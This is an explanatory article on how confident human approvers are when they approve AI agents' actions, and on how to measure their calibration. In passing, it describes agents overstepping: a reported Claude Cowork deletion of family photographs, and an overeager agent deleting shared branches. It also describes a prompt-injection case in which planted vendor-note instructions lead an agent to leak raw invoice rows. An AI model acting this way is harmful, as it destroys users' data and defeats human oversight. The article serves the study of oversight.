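# Overconfidence in people who approve AI agents' actions

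## What it means to approve an agent's action and be sure of it

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents stop before an action with consequences and show an approval prompt. A person, the approver, then allows or refuses the action. An approver is overconfident when they are more sure of their judgements than their record of right and wrong ones warrants. Psychologists have long studied overconfidence by asking people factual questions and recording how sure they are of each answer. With agents, the worry is that overconfidence may be concentrated in the approvals people feel surest about, and that nobody rechecks those approvals.

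### What the approver has in front of them

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent chooses a step, carries it out, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person's input. Not every step needs approval. Anthropic's help pages for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, divide an agent's tools into read tools, which look at an inbox or take a screenshot, and write tools, which create a calendar invite, delete a file or run a command. Approval prompts apply mostly to write tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. However, interactive sessions now start by default in a mode where a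 second model reviews actions instead.

Agents commonly ask users to approve their actions, but not all do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that four asked the user to decide at least some of the time. The fifth controlled a remote browser, and the researchers could not set any permissions for it.

A typical approval prompt describes only the next step, which may not include what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.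 The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, and the file name raises no suspicion, so an approver could read the whole prompt and be wrongly sure that the action is safe.

Approvals also vary in scope. The narrowest covers a single command, which a person judges before it runs, often without seeing what led up to it.

Approving a plan means accepting a course of action in advance. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, writes a proposal and normally leaves the source code alone until the user responds. The user can accept the plan and let the agent proceed, accept it but check each edit by hand, or send it back for more work. This choice also determines how closely the user will check the agent's later work. Users seem to take plans more seriously than single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39% of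 plans and 3% of single requests. But the agent may depart from an approved plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. They found that participants relied heavily on the plan when they later reviewed the result, treating it as an accurate account of what the agent had done. A good plan can therefore make users confident in work that nobody has examined.

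When an approver accepts finished work, the agent's actions have already run. The approver has more to go on, such as the changed files, but also far more to read, and a refusal can only undo harm that is still reversible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions, and moving on without reading the code.

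### Four outcomes

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a desktop and delete temporary office files, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder. The action is good if the folder holds only temporary files and bad if it holds family photographs. An action is bad when the approver should refuse it given the task and the facts, including facts the screen doesn't show.

| | The folder holds temporary files | The folder holds family photographs |
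|---|---|---|
| The approver allows the deletion | Right approval: the desktop is tidier | Wrong approval: the photographs are gone |
| The approver refuses the deletion | Wrong refusal: some clutter stays and the agent loses time | Right refusal: the photographs survive |

NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports a real case like this example. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov reportedly gave Claude Cowork permission to organise his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files", and lost 15 years of family photographs, which he later recovered through a cloud backup. According to the agent's own account, quoted in Futurism, its script ran a powerful delete command on a folder that the agent took to be separate and empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the event as an allegation because it rests on Davidov's report. By his account, he had agreed to a harmless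 aim, but that agreement did not protect him from a command that targeted the wrong folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several reasons an agent may propose a bad action: it makes an honest mistake about how far the action reaches, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads, it pursues a goal of its own, or it is overeager, meaning that it tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic says overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. For the same reason, a person who approves one can easily feel sure that it is right.

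The four outcomes come from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. They look for cues that point to a problem, and may miss them because of poor screens, short viewing times or lapses of attention. The theory also explains why one error rate is never enough. Someone who refuses every deletion will never lose a photograph, but will also block the deletions needed to tidy the desktop. Hossain and colleagues therefore score an approval screen on two figures, the share of violating proposals that people approve and the share of legitimate proposals that they approve.

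### Confidence, calibration and resolution

Confidence here means the approver's own estimate of the chance that a judgement is right, on a scale such as 50% (a coin toss) to 100% (certain). An approval is sure when that estimate is at or near the top of the scale.

Calibration is how closely an approver's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If an approver is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 judgements they make with 90% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds the share of judgements that are right. Resolution, which is easily confused with calibration, is how well an approver's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones, whatever their average confidence. An approver with good resolution feels noticeably less sure of the judgements that turn out to be wrong.

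How much calibration and resolution can differ depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are bad. If ten of 1,000 prompts to delete a folder are for folders holding something the owner wants to keep, the base rate is 1%. Suppose the approver allows all 1,000 deletions, including the ten bad ones, and is 99% sure each time. The approver is right 990 times, or 99% of the time, so calibration is perfect. But resolution is zero, because the approver is as sure about the bad deletions as about the harmless ones.

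This approver's confidence isn't exaggerated, but it is useless as a warning, because the approver stopped none of the bad deletions. That matters more to the owner of the photographs than how often the approver is right when sure. A manager who hears only that this happens 99% of the time may relax.

Automation bias is a related term, but it describes what people do rather than how sure they feel. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. An approval prompt is already such a suggestion, since the agent has chosen the step before the person sees it. Someone who goes along with the agent despite having doubts shows automation bias without overconfidence. Overconfidence can also occur without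 automation bias, as when someone checks a folder personally, misreads what is in it, and approves the step feeling very sure.

### Three claims under one name

"Certainty asymmetry" is an umbrella term for three claims about approvers. The calibration claim is that overconfidence is greatest at the top of the confidence scale. The resolution claim is that confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones less well for approvals than for refusals. The re-checking claim is that people re-check approvals they were sure of less often than approvals they had doubts about. In the deletion example, any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

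Approvers can be overconfident only in the judgements they are most sure of, even when confidence is equally informative about approvals and refusals and doesn't affect which approvals are re-examined. Suppose an approver is 99% sure of half their judgements and right in 90% of those, and 70% sure of the other half and right in 70%. These figures are the same for approvals and refusals, and a colleague re-examines a randomly chosen tenth of the approvals. The approver is overconfident by nine percentage points when 99% sure, and not overconfident when 70% sure.

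For the resolution claim, suppose the approver who allowed 1,000 deletions at 99% confidence also refused some other prompts. They were 60% sure of some refusals and 99% sure of others, and were right at those rates. Their confidence now helps identify mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals. But they aren't overconfident at any level of confidence, and if a lottery again decides which decisions get a second look, the re-checking claim is false too.

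The re-checking claim can be true of an approver whose judgement is not at fault. Such an approver might be right 99% of the time when they are 99% sure and 70% of the time when they are 70% sure, for both approvals and refusals. They open the folder again before the command runs if they are only 70% sure of an approval, but not if they are 99% sure. This is a sensible use of limited time, because 30 in 100 of the approvals they re-check are wrong, compared with one in 100 of the others.

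So skipping the second look is not in itself a mistake, but it does harm when combined with other errors. If one in ten of the approvals a person is sure of is in fact wrong, that person has stopped checking where checking was needed. If bad deletions feel just like harmless ones, as they did to the approver of the 1,000, re-checking only the doubtful approvals will never catch them. The evidence also has to match the claim. A survey in which people admit to looking less closely at an agent they trust is evidence about re-checking, but it doesn't show whether the approvals they are sure of are wrong more often than they think.

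### Feeling sure and not looking

Approvers may often make no judgement at all, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. Anthropic infers from the high approval rate in Claude Code that many users click through prompts "reflexively", and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A person in that state is neither sure nor unsure that the folder is safe to delete, because they haven't considered it. If a researcher interrupts to ask how confident they are, they may make up a number on the spot.

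*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. These are self-reports, and the 48% figure for careful reading is probably too high.

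In a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a defect without any failing test to reveal it. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defect. These participants had looked at the work but misjudged it. Some ran checks too general to expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it.

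A log of approvals records the same click whether someone has stopped reading the prompts or reads them and is satisfied, so a high approval rate cannot show which is happening. Fewer prompts might bring back the attention of someone who has stopped reading, but would do little for someone who reads each prompt and finds it unremarkable. The distinction is also not sharp. Of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, one knew when they were not evaluating the agent's work and called it "more of a discipline problem", while another thought they might not notice it on a busy day.

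### Why doubt matters in practice

Doubt leads people to check again. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 77% when it would write something, delete something or raise the agent's privileges. Trust has the opposite effect, with 32% saying they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. None of these findings directly compares approvals people were sure of with ones they doubted, so they are only indirect evidence that doubt leads to re-checking, but all of them are consistent with it.

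Approvers who are allowed to ask for help will therefore ask about the cases that trouble them. Someone who is uneasy about a folder opens it, calls its owner, or refuses the action, while someone who is sure approves the command and it runs. Unless someone else has a reason to examine that approval, the first sign of a mistake may be that the folder is missing.

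## How to measure whether sure approvals are right

An approval log records what people clicked, but not which actions were bad. To measure whether sure approvals are right, a tester needs actions that somebody has independently classified as good or bad. The approver approves or refuses each action, then states how confident they are. The tester groups the answers by confidence and scores approvals and refusals separately.

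### Finding actions of known status

One way to test approvers is to plant bad actions, which cannot run, among the agent's own requests. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that financial firms do this periodically, intercept the planted proposals before they take effect, and record how many the reviewers catch. Firms would consider the catch rate alongside log data such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Under this scheme, if the logs show that approvers accept by reflex, the firm can no longer classify the agent as one whose every material action a person approves, even if its settings require that approval. Anthropic planted actions in a test of Claude Code by changing the text of one prompt per session.

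Planting bad actions gives the tester more of them than ordinary work does, but the result holds only for the kinds the tester thought of. A command to wipe a whole disk is easier to spot than a command to delete the wrong folder, so a tester who plants only the first will overrate the approver. Planted prompts should look like the agent's own, and some harmless prompts should resemble the planted ones. Otherwise approvers may learn to recognise the test.

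The tester has to decide in advance which actions should be approved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), every participant faced the same 18 actions. The researchers had labelled 11 as required by the task and seven as overreach. Participants later reviewed the actions that had run and marked each one as fine, unwanted or "not sure". Such a review helps check the labels, because a user may be happy with something the tester calls overreach. It can't show whether users refused actions they would have wanted, because those actions never ran.

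Some test items are unfair to the approver. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) warned about "deceptive" questions, which most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Nobody can be well calibrated on a set of mostly deceptive questions. An approval prompt that leaves out the decisive fact has the same effect. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, an approver who sees only the file name report.csv can't know that the file contains forbidden rows. If they approve it and feel sure, the screen is more to blame than their judgement. It therefore helps to record where the approver could have found the evidence against each planted action.

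The other source is an audit. Someone with more time and better access takes a random sample of past decisions and works out whether each action was bad. Unlike planting, audits cover real actions at their real frequency. But they find few bad actions when bad actions are rare, and auditors make mistakes too. The auditor shouldn't know what the approver decided or how sure they were. Approvers must state their confidence when they decide, because people who know how things turned out may misremember how sure they felt. The sample should include refusals, although the auditor then has to work out what the refused action would have done.

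Random sampling is important for estimating how often approvals are wrong. Anthropic reviewed real Claude Code sessions, but only ones that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. That figure is useful for comparing manual approval with other modes, but not for estimating how often manual approval goes wrong in general.

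### Asking for the decision, then the confidence

The approver should allow or refuse the action first, as they would at work, and then see the question about confidence. If the question comes first, it may make them take a second look that they would not normally take. Even when it comes afterwards, people who expect it every time may read the prompts more carefully. A tester can check for this by asking the question on a random half of the prompts and comparing the approval rates of the two halves.

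Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two ways to ask people how confident they are. In the half-range method, a person picks one of two answers and gives the chance that it is right, which can't sensibly be below 50%. In the full-range method, the person gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one fixed statement is true. The full range suits approvals better, because approvers consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who thinks a folder is 80% likely to hold only temporary files might still sensibly refuse to delete it, because deleting it could lose family photographs. They are only 20% confident that the deletion would be bad, and a scale that starts at 50% would force them to misreport that.

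Many studies use ratings instead of probabilities. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final code met all the requirements. To compare such ratings with accuracy, a researcher has to choose how to convert them to probabilities. A rating of 4 becomes 80% if the researcher divides it by 5, 75% if the scale runs from 0% to 100%, and 87.5% if it runs from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. Someone who is right 80% of the time when they answer 4 is well calibrated under the first conversion, underconfident under the second and overconfident under the third. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person was right.

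Ratings still rank decisions by confidence, so they can show whether a person is surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones. They work best for comparing decisions made by the same person. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. When participants gave a higher rating than they usually did, they had typically spent longer on the task. But people who gave high ratings in general had not spent significantly longer than people who gave low ones.

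### The calibration gap at each level of confidence

Suppose a tester shows one approver 200 requests to delete a folder. Half of the folders hold only temporary files, and the other half hold something the owner wants to keep. The approver allows 120 deletions and refuses 80, with a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% each time. The calibration gap at each level is the stated confidence minus the share of decisions that were right:

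gap = *f* − *c*

Here *f* is the confidence and *c* is the share right at that level. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Decision | Confidence | Number | Right | Share right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| Approve | 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | +10 |
| Approve | 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +20 |
| Refuse | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| Refuse | 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 |
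| Refuse | 95% | 30 | 29 | 97% | −2 |

This approver is most overconfident in their surest approvals and hardly overconfident in refusals. If the tester had pooled the two kinds of decision, the gap at 95% would have been about 13 points, which understates the overconfidence in approvals and overstates it in refusals.

Confidence can be useless for spotting mistakes even when the gap is zero, as with the approver who allowed 1,000 deletions, all at 99% confidence.

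### The Brier score

The Brier score is a single number for how far stated probabilities are from what happened. It gives each decision an outcome of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared difference from the stated confidence:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A right approval at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. In the folder test, the approver scores 0.227 on approvals and 0.132 on refusals.

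Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, showed in the early 1970s how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = *C*(1 − *C*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *c*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*c* − *C*)²

*C* is the share of all decisions that were right, *n* is the number of decisions at one level of confidence, and the sums run over the levels. The first part depends only on how often the person was right, and is largest when they are right half the time. The middle part measures calibration, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the share right. The last part measures resolution, which is how much the share right varies between levels. More resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

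| | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy part | 0.207 | 0.152 |
| Calibration part (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Resolution part (higher is better) | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Brier score | 0.227 | 0.132 |

The Brier score is easy to misread because most of it comes from accuracy. Hossain and colleagues compared two approval screens with the same facts, one that listed them in time order and one that also connected them into a statement of what the action would do. The Brier score improved from 0.164 with the list to 0.143 with the connected version, which the researchers describe as better calibration. But participants were also right more often with the connected version, in 80.8% of decisions against 77.5%. That alone lowers the accuracy part of the score from 0.174 to 0.155, which is nearly all of the difference. So people made somewhat better decisions, but there is little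 sign that they became better at knowing which ones were right.

Another drawback of the calibration part is that it squares the gaps, so it is the same for someone who is ten points overconfident and someone who is ten points underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted this problem with all the overall measures they reviewed. Measuring overconfidence requires looking at the signed gaps as well.

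### The curve that relates confidence to correctness

Resolution can also be measured from confidence ratings in a way that doesn't depend on the numbers attached to them. This measure is the chance that the approver was surer of a randomly chosen right approval than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that the approver was surer of every right approval than of any wrong one.

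The usual way to calculate it is to draw a curve and measure the area under it. The folder test produced 85 right approvals and 35 wrong ones. The approver was 95% confident in 45 of the right ones (53%) and 15 of the wrong ones (43%), and at least 80% confident in 73 of the right ones (86%) and 27 of the wrong ones (77%). Each pair of percentages gives a point, with the wrong approvals on the horizontal axis and the right ones on the vertical axis. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, through these points, to 100% on both axes. Fleming and Lau call the area under it AUROC2, for the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic. "Type 2" means that it concerns judgements about one's own decisions.

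The area is 0.56 for this person's approvals and 0.75 for their refusals, so their confidence helps very little in identifying mistaken approvals but a fair amount in identifying mistaken refusals. The area across all 200 decisions is 0.61, which is too high for the approvals and too low for the refusals.

In *I know that I know*, Polyanskaya (2023) found a similar problem in real data. Volunteers listened to or watched a stream of items that contained recurring triplets, then said whether a test sequence was one of those triplets and how sure they were. In the task with everyday sounds, an overall score would have concealed a difference between "yes" and "no" answers: volunteers were more confident in right "yes" answers than in wrong ones, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong "no" answers.

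Her study also shows why it matters how answers are grouped. When she grouped them by whether the sequence had occurred, she found that for sequences that had not, people were mostly more confident when they were wrong. This could be partly because people were more confident whenever they answered "yes", which is the wrong answer for a sequence that did not occur. For approvals, it is more useful to group by decision, because someone choosing which approvals to re-check knows what the approver decided but not yet whether the action was bad.

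The area doesn't measure how many bad actions got through, and it can't be calculated for a person with no wrong approvals. It also depends on how hard the task is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people know when they are right, using data from simple two-choice tasks. The area rose strongly when the task became easier. It also rose somewhat when he recoded the ratings to be higher overall, although in theory it should not depend on how readily people give high ratings. A higher area on a new approval screen may therefore mean only that the screen made bad actions easier to spot.

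### Meta-d′

Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is meant to allow for difficulty. It builds on d′, signal detection theory's standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart. To calculate d′, one converts the share of bad actions the approver refused and the share of good actions they refused to positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. In the folder test these shares are 65% and 15%, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

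An ideal approver's confidence would make full use of the evidence behind each decision. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an approver would need to produce the real approver's pattern of confidence. If meta-d′ were 1.0 for the folder test, its ratio to d′ would be about 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that the person lost 30% of the evidence behind their decisions when judging their own confidence.

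The ratio makes comparisons between easy and hard tests fairer, and Rahnev found that it depends on difficulty much less than the area does. But it relies on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, and the standard version combines both kinds of answer, which Polyanskaya criticises. For someone running an approval process, the signed gaps and the area for approvals alone are easier to explain and closer to what they need to know.

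### How the share of bad actions changes the answer

Half of the actions in the folder test were bad. The share is probably far smaller in ordinary work, which changes how often approvals are right even if the approver behaves the same way.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found that programmers accepted 73.9% of correct items and 51% of incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both. Suppose people with those acceptance rates judge 20,000 items.

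| | Half the items are bad | 5% of the items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good items approved | 7,390 | 14,041 |
| Bad items approved | 5,100 | 510 |
| **Share of approvals that are right** | **59%** | **96.5%** |
| Bad items refused | 4,900 | 490 |
| Good items refused | 2,610 | 4,959 |
| **Share of refusals that are right** | **65%** | **9%** |
| Share of bad items approved | 51% | 51% |

The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, is:

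share of approvals that are right = (1 − *b*) × *g* / [(1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *w*]

Here *g* is the share of good items that people approve and *w* is the share of bad items that they approve. With *b* at 0.05, *g* at 0.739 and *w* at 0.51, 96.5% of approvals are right, compared with 95% if people approved everything. Only 9% of refusals are right, a far lower share than before, because there are many more good items to refuse by mistake. People are no more cautious than before, and they approve about half of the bad items in both columns.

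The same arithmetic changes the result for the approver in the folder test. At 95% confidence, they approved 45 of the 100 good deletions and 15 of the 100 bad ones, so 75% of these approvals were right. If they behave the same way at work, where 5% of deletions are bad, then among 2,000 requests they will make 855 right approvals and 15 wrong ones at that confidence, so 98% will be right. They would then be underconfident by three points at work, despite being overconfident by 20 points in the test.

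A claim about overconfidence in approvals therefore means little without the base rate in the data. The area for approvals alone doesn't have this problem. A lower base rate makes wrong approvals rarer, but if people behave the same way, it doesn't change how sure they feel about each one. It is best to use both sources of known actions. Planted actions show how often people approve good and bad actions at each level of confidence, and random audits show how often bad actions occur. The formula then gives the share of sure approvals that are right in practice. This assumes that people treat planted actions like real ones, and that they stay as alert when bad actions are rare as when they are common. The second assumption is more doubtful, so planted actions should be rare too.

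### Two questions about a sure approval

The share of sure approvals that were given to good actions shows how often sure approvals are right. Whether being sure means that a bad action would have been caught is a separate question, and answering it requires taking all the bad actions and counting how many the approver refused.

When 5% of deletions are bad, the answer to the first question is 98% for the approver in the folder test. On the second question, the approver refuses 65 of every 100 bad deletions, approves 20 with some doubt, and approves 15 while feeling sure. If the agent proposed fewer bad deletions, the first figure would improve even if the approver stopped reading the prompts, but the second set of figures would not.

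The approver's confidence is only weak evidence that an approval is right. They are 95% sure of 53% of their right approvals and 43% of their wrong ones, so knowing that they were sure raises the odds that an approval is right by a factor of only about 1.2. The share of sure approvals that are right is as high as 98% mostly because the agent usually behaves well.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. The first is for estimating how many harmful actions last month's sure approvals let through. Someone deciding whether having a person approve each step is enough reason to give the agent access to something valuable needs the second, since the approver is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

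### How many decisions are enough

Audits of sure approvals will often find no errors, which puts an upper bound on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If a share *p* of sure approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes 300 clean audits to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of sure approvals are wrong, and 3,000 to lower the bound to 0.1%. For 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so a bound of 1% takes 460 clean audits. A single error among 300 audits raises the 95% bound to about 1.6%.

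Researchers use the rule to judge drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it works for samples of more than 30, and its users should also ask how thorough the search for side effects was. Audits need the same check, because if auditors notice only half of the wrong approvals they look at, 300 clean audits bound the true error rate at 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule applies to subgroups. To bound the error rate of sure approvals, all 300 audits must be of sure approvals, because 300 audits of approvals in general may include only a few dozen sure ones.

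Clean audits don't show that the approver would catch a bad action. If one action in 200 is bad and the approver allows everything, there is still a 22% chance that 300 random audits find no error. Measuring the catch rate requires bad actions. If 1% of actions are bad, an approver has to answer about 3,000 prompts to see 30 bad ones, so planting 30 is much quicker. If the approver catches all 30, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 10%. If they catch around half of 100 planted actions, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

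Splitting decisions by confidence leaves fewer in each group, which makes the estimates less precise. In the folder test, 45 of 60 sure approvals were right, and a 95% interval for the true share runs from 63% to 84%. That is enough to conclude that 95% confidence was too high. Of the 20 approvals at 60% confidence, 60% were right, but the interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the true share could be well above or below the stated confidence.

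Many decisions by the same few people also provide less evidence than the same number by different people. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from 80 people, who made 12 each, and the same scenarios recurred. Some people approve more readily than others, and some scenarios are harder, so the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for both. Treating the 960 decisions as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

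Scoring individuals takes even more data. Rahnev split each person's decisions into two halves and checked whether the halves gave similar scores. With 100 decisions at a time, the correlation between them averaged 0.86 across the 17 measures, but with 50 it fell to 0.42. Scores also varied from day to day. Even with 400 decisions a day, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ had a reliability across days of only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Those decisions came from laboratory tasks in which errors were common. If an approver gets three of 100 decisions wrong, there are only three errors from which to judge whether they are less confident when wrong. *Knowing that you know that you know?* deals with empty categories by adding 0.5 to every count, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't replace the missing evidence. A firm that gives each approver a few dozen planted actions can pool the results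 to judge its process, but they aren't reliable enough to rank staff by how well they know their own mistakes.

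## How to rule out a statistical artefact

Even in a test with plenty of decisions, if approvers who say they are 95% sure are right only 75% of the time, they may be misjudging their own work, but the tester may also have chosen prompts, a scale and a calculation that would make almost anyone look overconfident. A pattern that comes from how a study is set up and scored is a statistical artefact. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of the overconfidence found in studies is an artefact.

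### Answers that people called certain

The best-known evidence on answers people feel certain about comes from 1977, when Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people hundreds of general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People picked an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time, according to Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

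To rule out misconceptions about probability as the cause, the researchers ran another experiment in which people stated odds instead of probabilities. Participants saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and judged which was more common in the United States. Their odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1, which is 75% confidence. Beyond that, their odds rose much faster than their accuracy. At 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and even between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 they were right only 85 to 90% of the time.

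The researchers then checked whether people had misunderstood the task or weren't taking it seriously. Even after a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probability, people still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right. When the researchers offered bets on answers that people had rated at 50 to 1 or better, 39 of 42 people accepted, though they would have lost more than $140 between them. So people seem to have believed their odds. But the experiments don't show whether they would be as overconfident on questions that nobody had picked for a quiz.

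### The hard-easy effect

In the same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Plous reports that 53% of the answers were right, while average confidence was 68%. Another group read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. On easier questions the gap shrank, and once people were right more than about 80% of the time they were often underconfident, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

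The hard-easy effect is a difference in overconfidence between whole sets of questions, while the calibration claim about approvers concerns differences between levels of confidence within a set. People can be most overconfident on the hardest set and also, within each set, most overconfident when they feel sure, but showing one pattern does not establish the other.

### Items that are hard, feel easy or mislead

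An item is hard if few people get it right, but a hard item doesn't always feel hard. An approver who sees a long, garbled command may have no idea what it does, and will probably refuse it or ask someone. A request to delete a folder called "old_temp" feels easy and is usually easy to judge correctly.

A misleading item is one that most people get wrong while feeling confident, like the "deceptive" question about potatoes. If "old_temp" holds the only copy of the family photographs, its name misleads everyone who relies on it. On a question with two answers, people who guess are right about half the time, so a score well below 50% suggests that something is drawing people to the wrong answer.

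In medicine, too, confidence does not always fall when cases get harder. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) reports results for seven cases. Participants were right 54% of the time on one case and 35% on another, but their average confidence was slightly higher on the second, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 6.1. Average accuracy across all seven cases would not show how much of the overconfidence came from the second case.

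### Why unbiased people can show the same pattern

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues on three grounds that the hard-easy effect would appear even if people had no tendency to overrate their answers.

One artefact arises because the confidence scale has ends. If confidence can't go below 50%, someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident, and someone who is right every time can't be overconfident. Any random error in stating confidence therefore pushes the results towards overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones. The full-range scale, from 0 to 100%, has the same problem in another form, and Juslin and colleagues say that its end effects can't be told apart from a real bias.

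Another reason is that accuracy is used twice, once to compare approvers' performance and once to calculate their overconfidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck lowers accuracy and raises overconfidence by the same amount. Suppose two approvers each have a 75% chance of being right on each prompt, and both are always 75% confident. On 20 prompts, one gets 17 right and the other 13. The lucky one appears underconfident by ten points and the unlucky one overconfident by ten. A researcher might conclude that the worst approvers are the most overconfident, even though these two don't differ. Measuring accuracy on half of the prompts and overconfidence on the other half prevents the same luck from affecting both measures.

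Many studies don't take that precaution. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 12 images of skin conditions to 61 medical students. They then classed the six images that the students diagnosed most accurately as easy and the other six as difficult. On the difficult images, the students were right 20% of the time and 56% confident, while on the easy ones their accuracy and confidence were both close to 68%. Sorting the images this way must have exaggerated the contrast somewhat. But each image's score is based on 61 answers, which gives a standard error of only five or six points, so luck can't explain most of the 36-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the difficult images.

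The last reason is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. If a researcher selects the answers with the highest confidence, the accuracy of those answers will usually be less extreme. Some of this regression comes from measurement error, but some is real. There may be topics on which people know little and are reliably too confident. Even so, Juslin and colleagues doubt that biased thinking is the cause. If people are overconfident because they look only for evidence that supports their answer, it is hard to see why they would do the opposite on easy questions.

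### A noisy judge with no bias

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explored how random error alone affects such results. This error can make an unbiased approver look overconfident at the top of the confidence scale.

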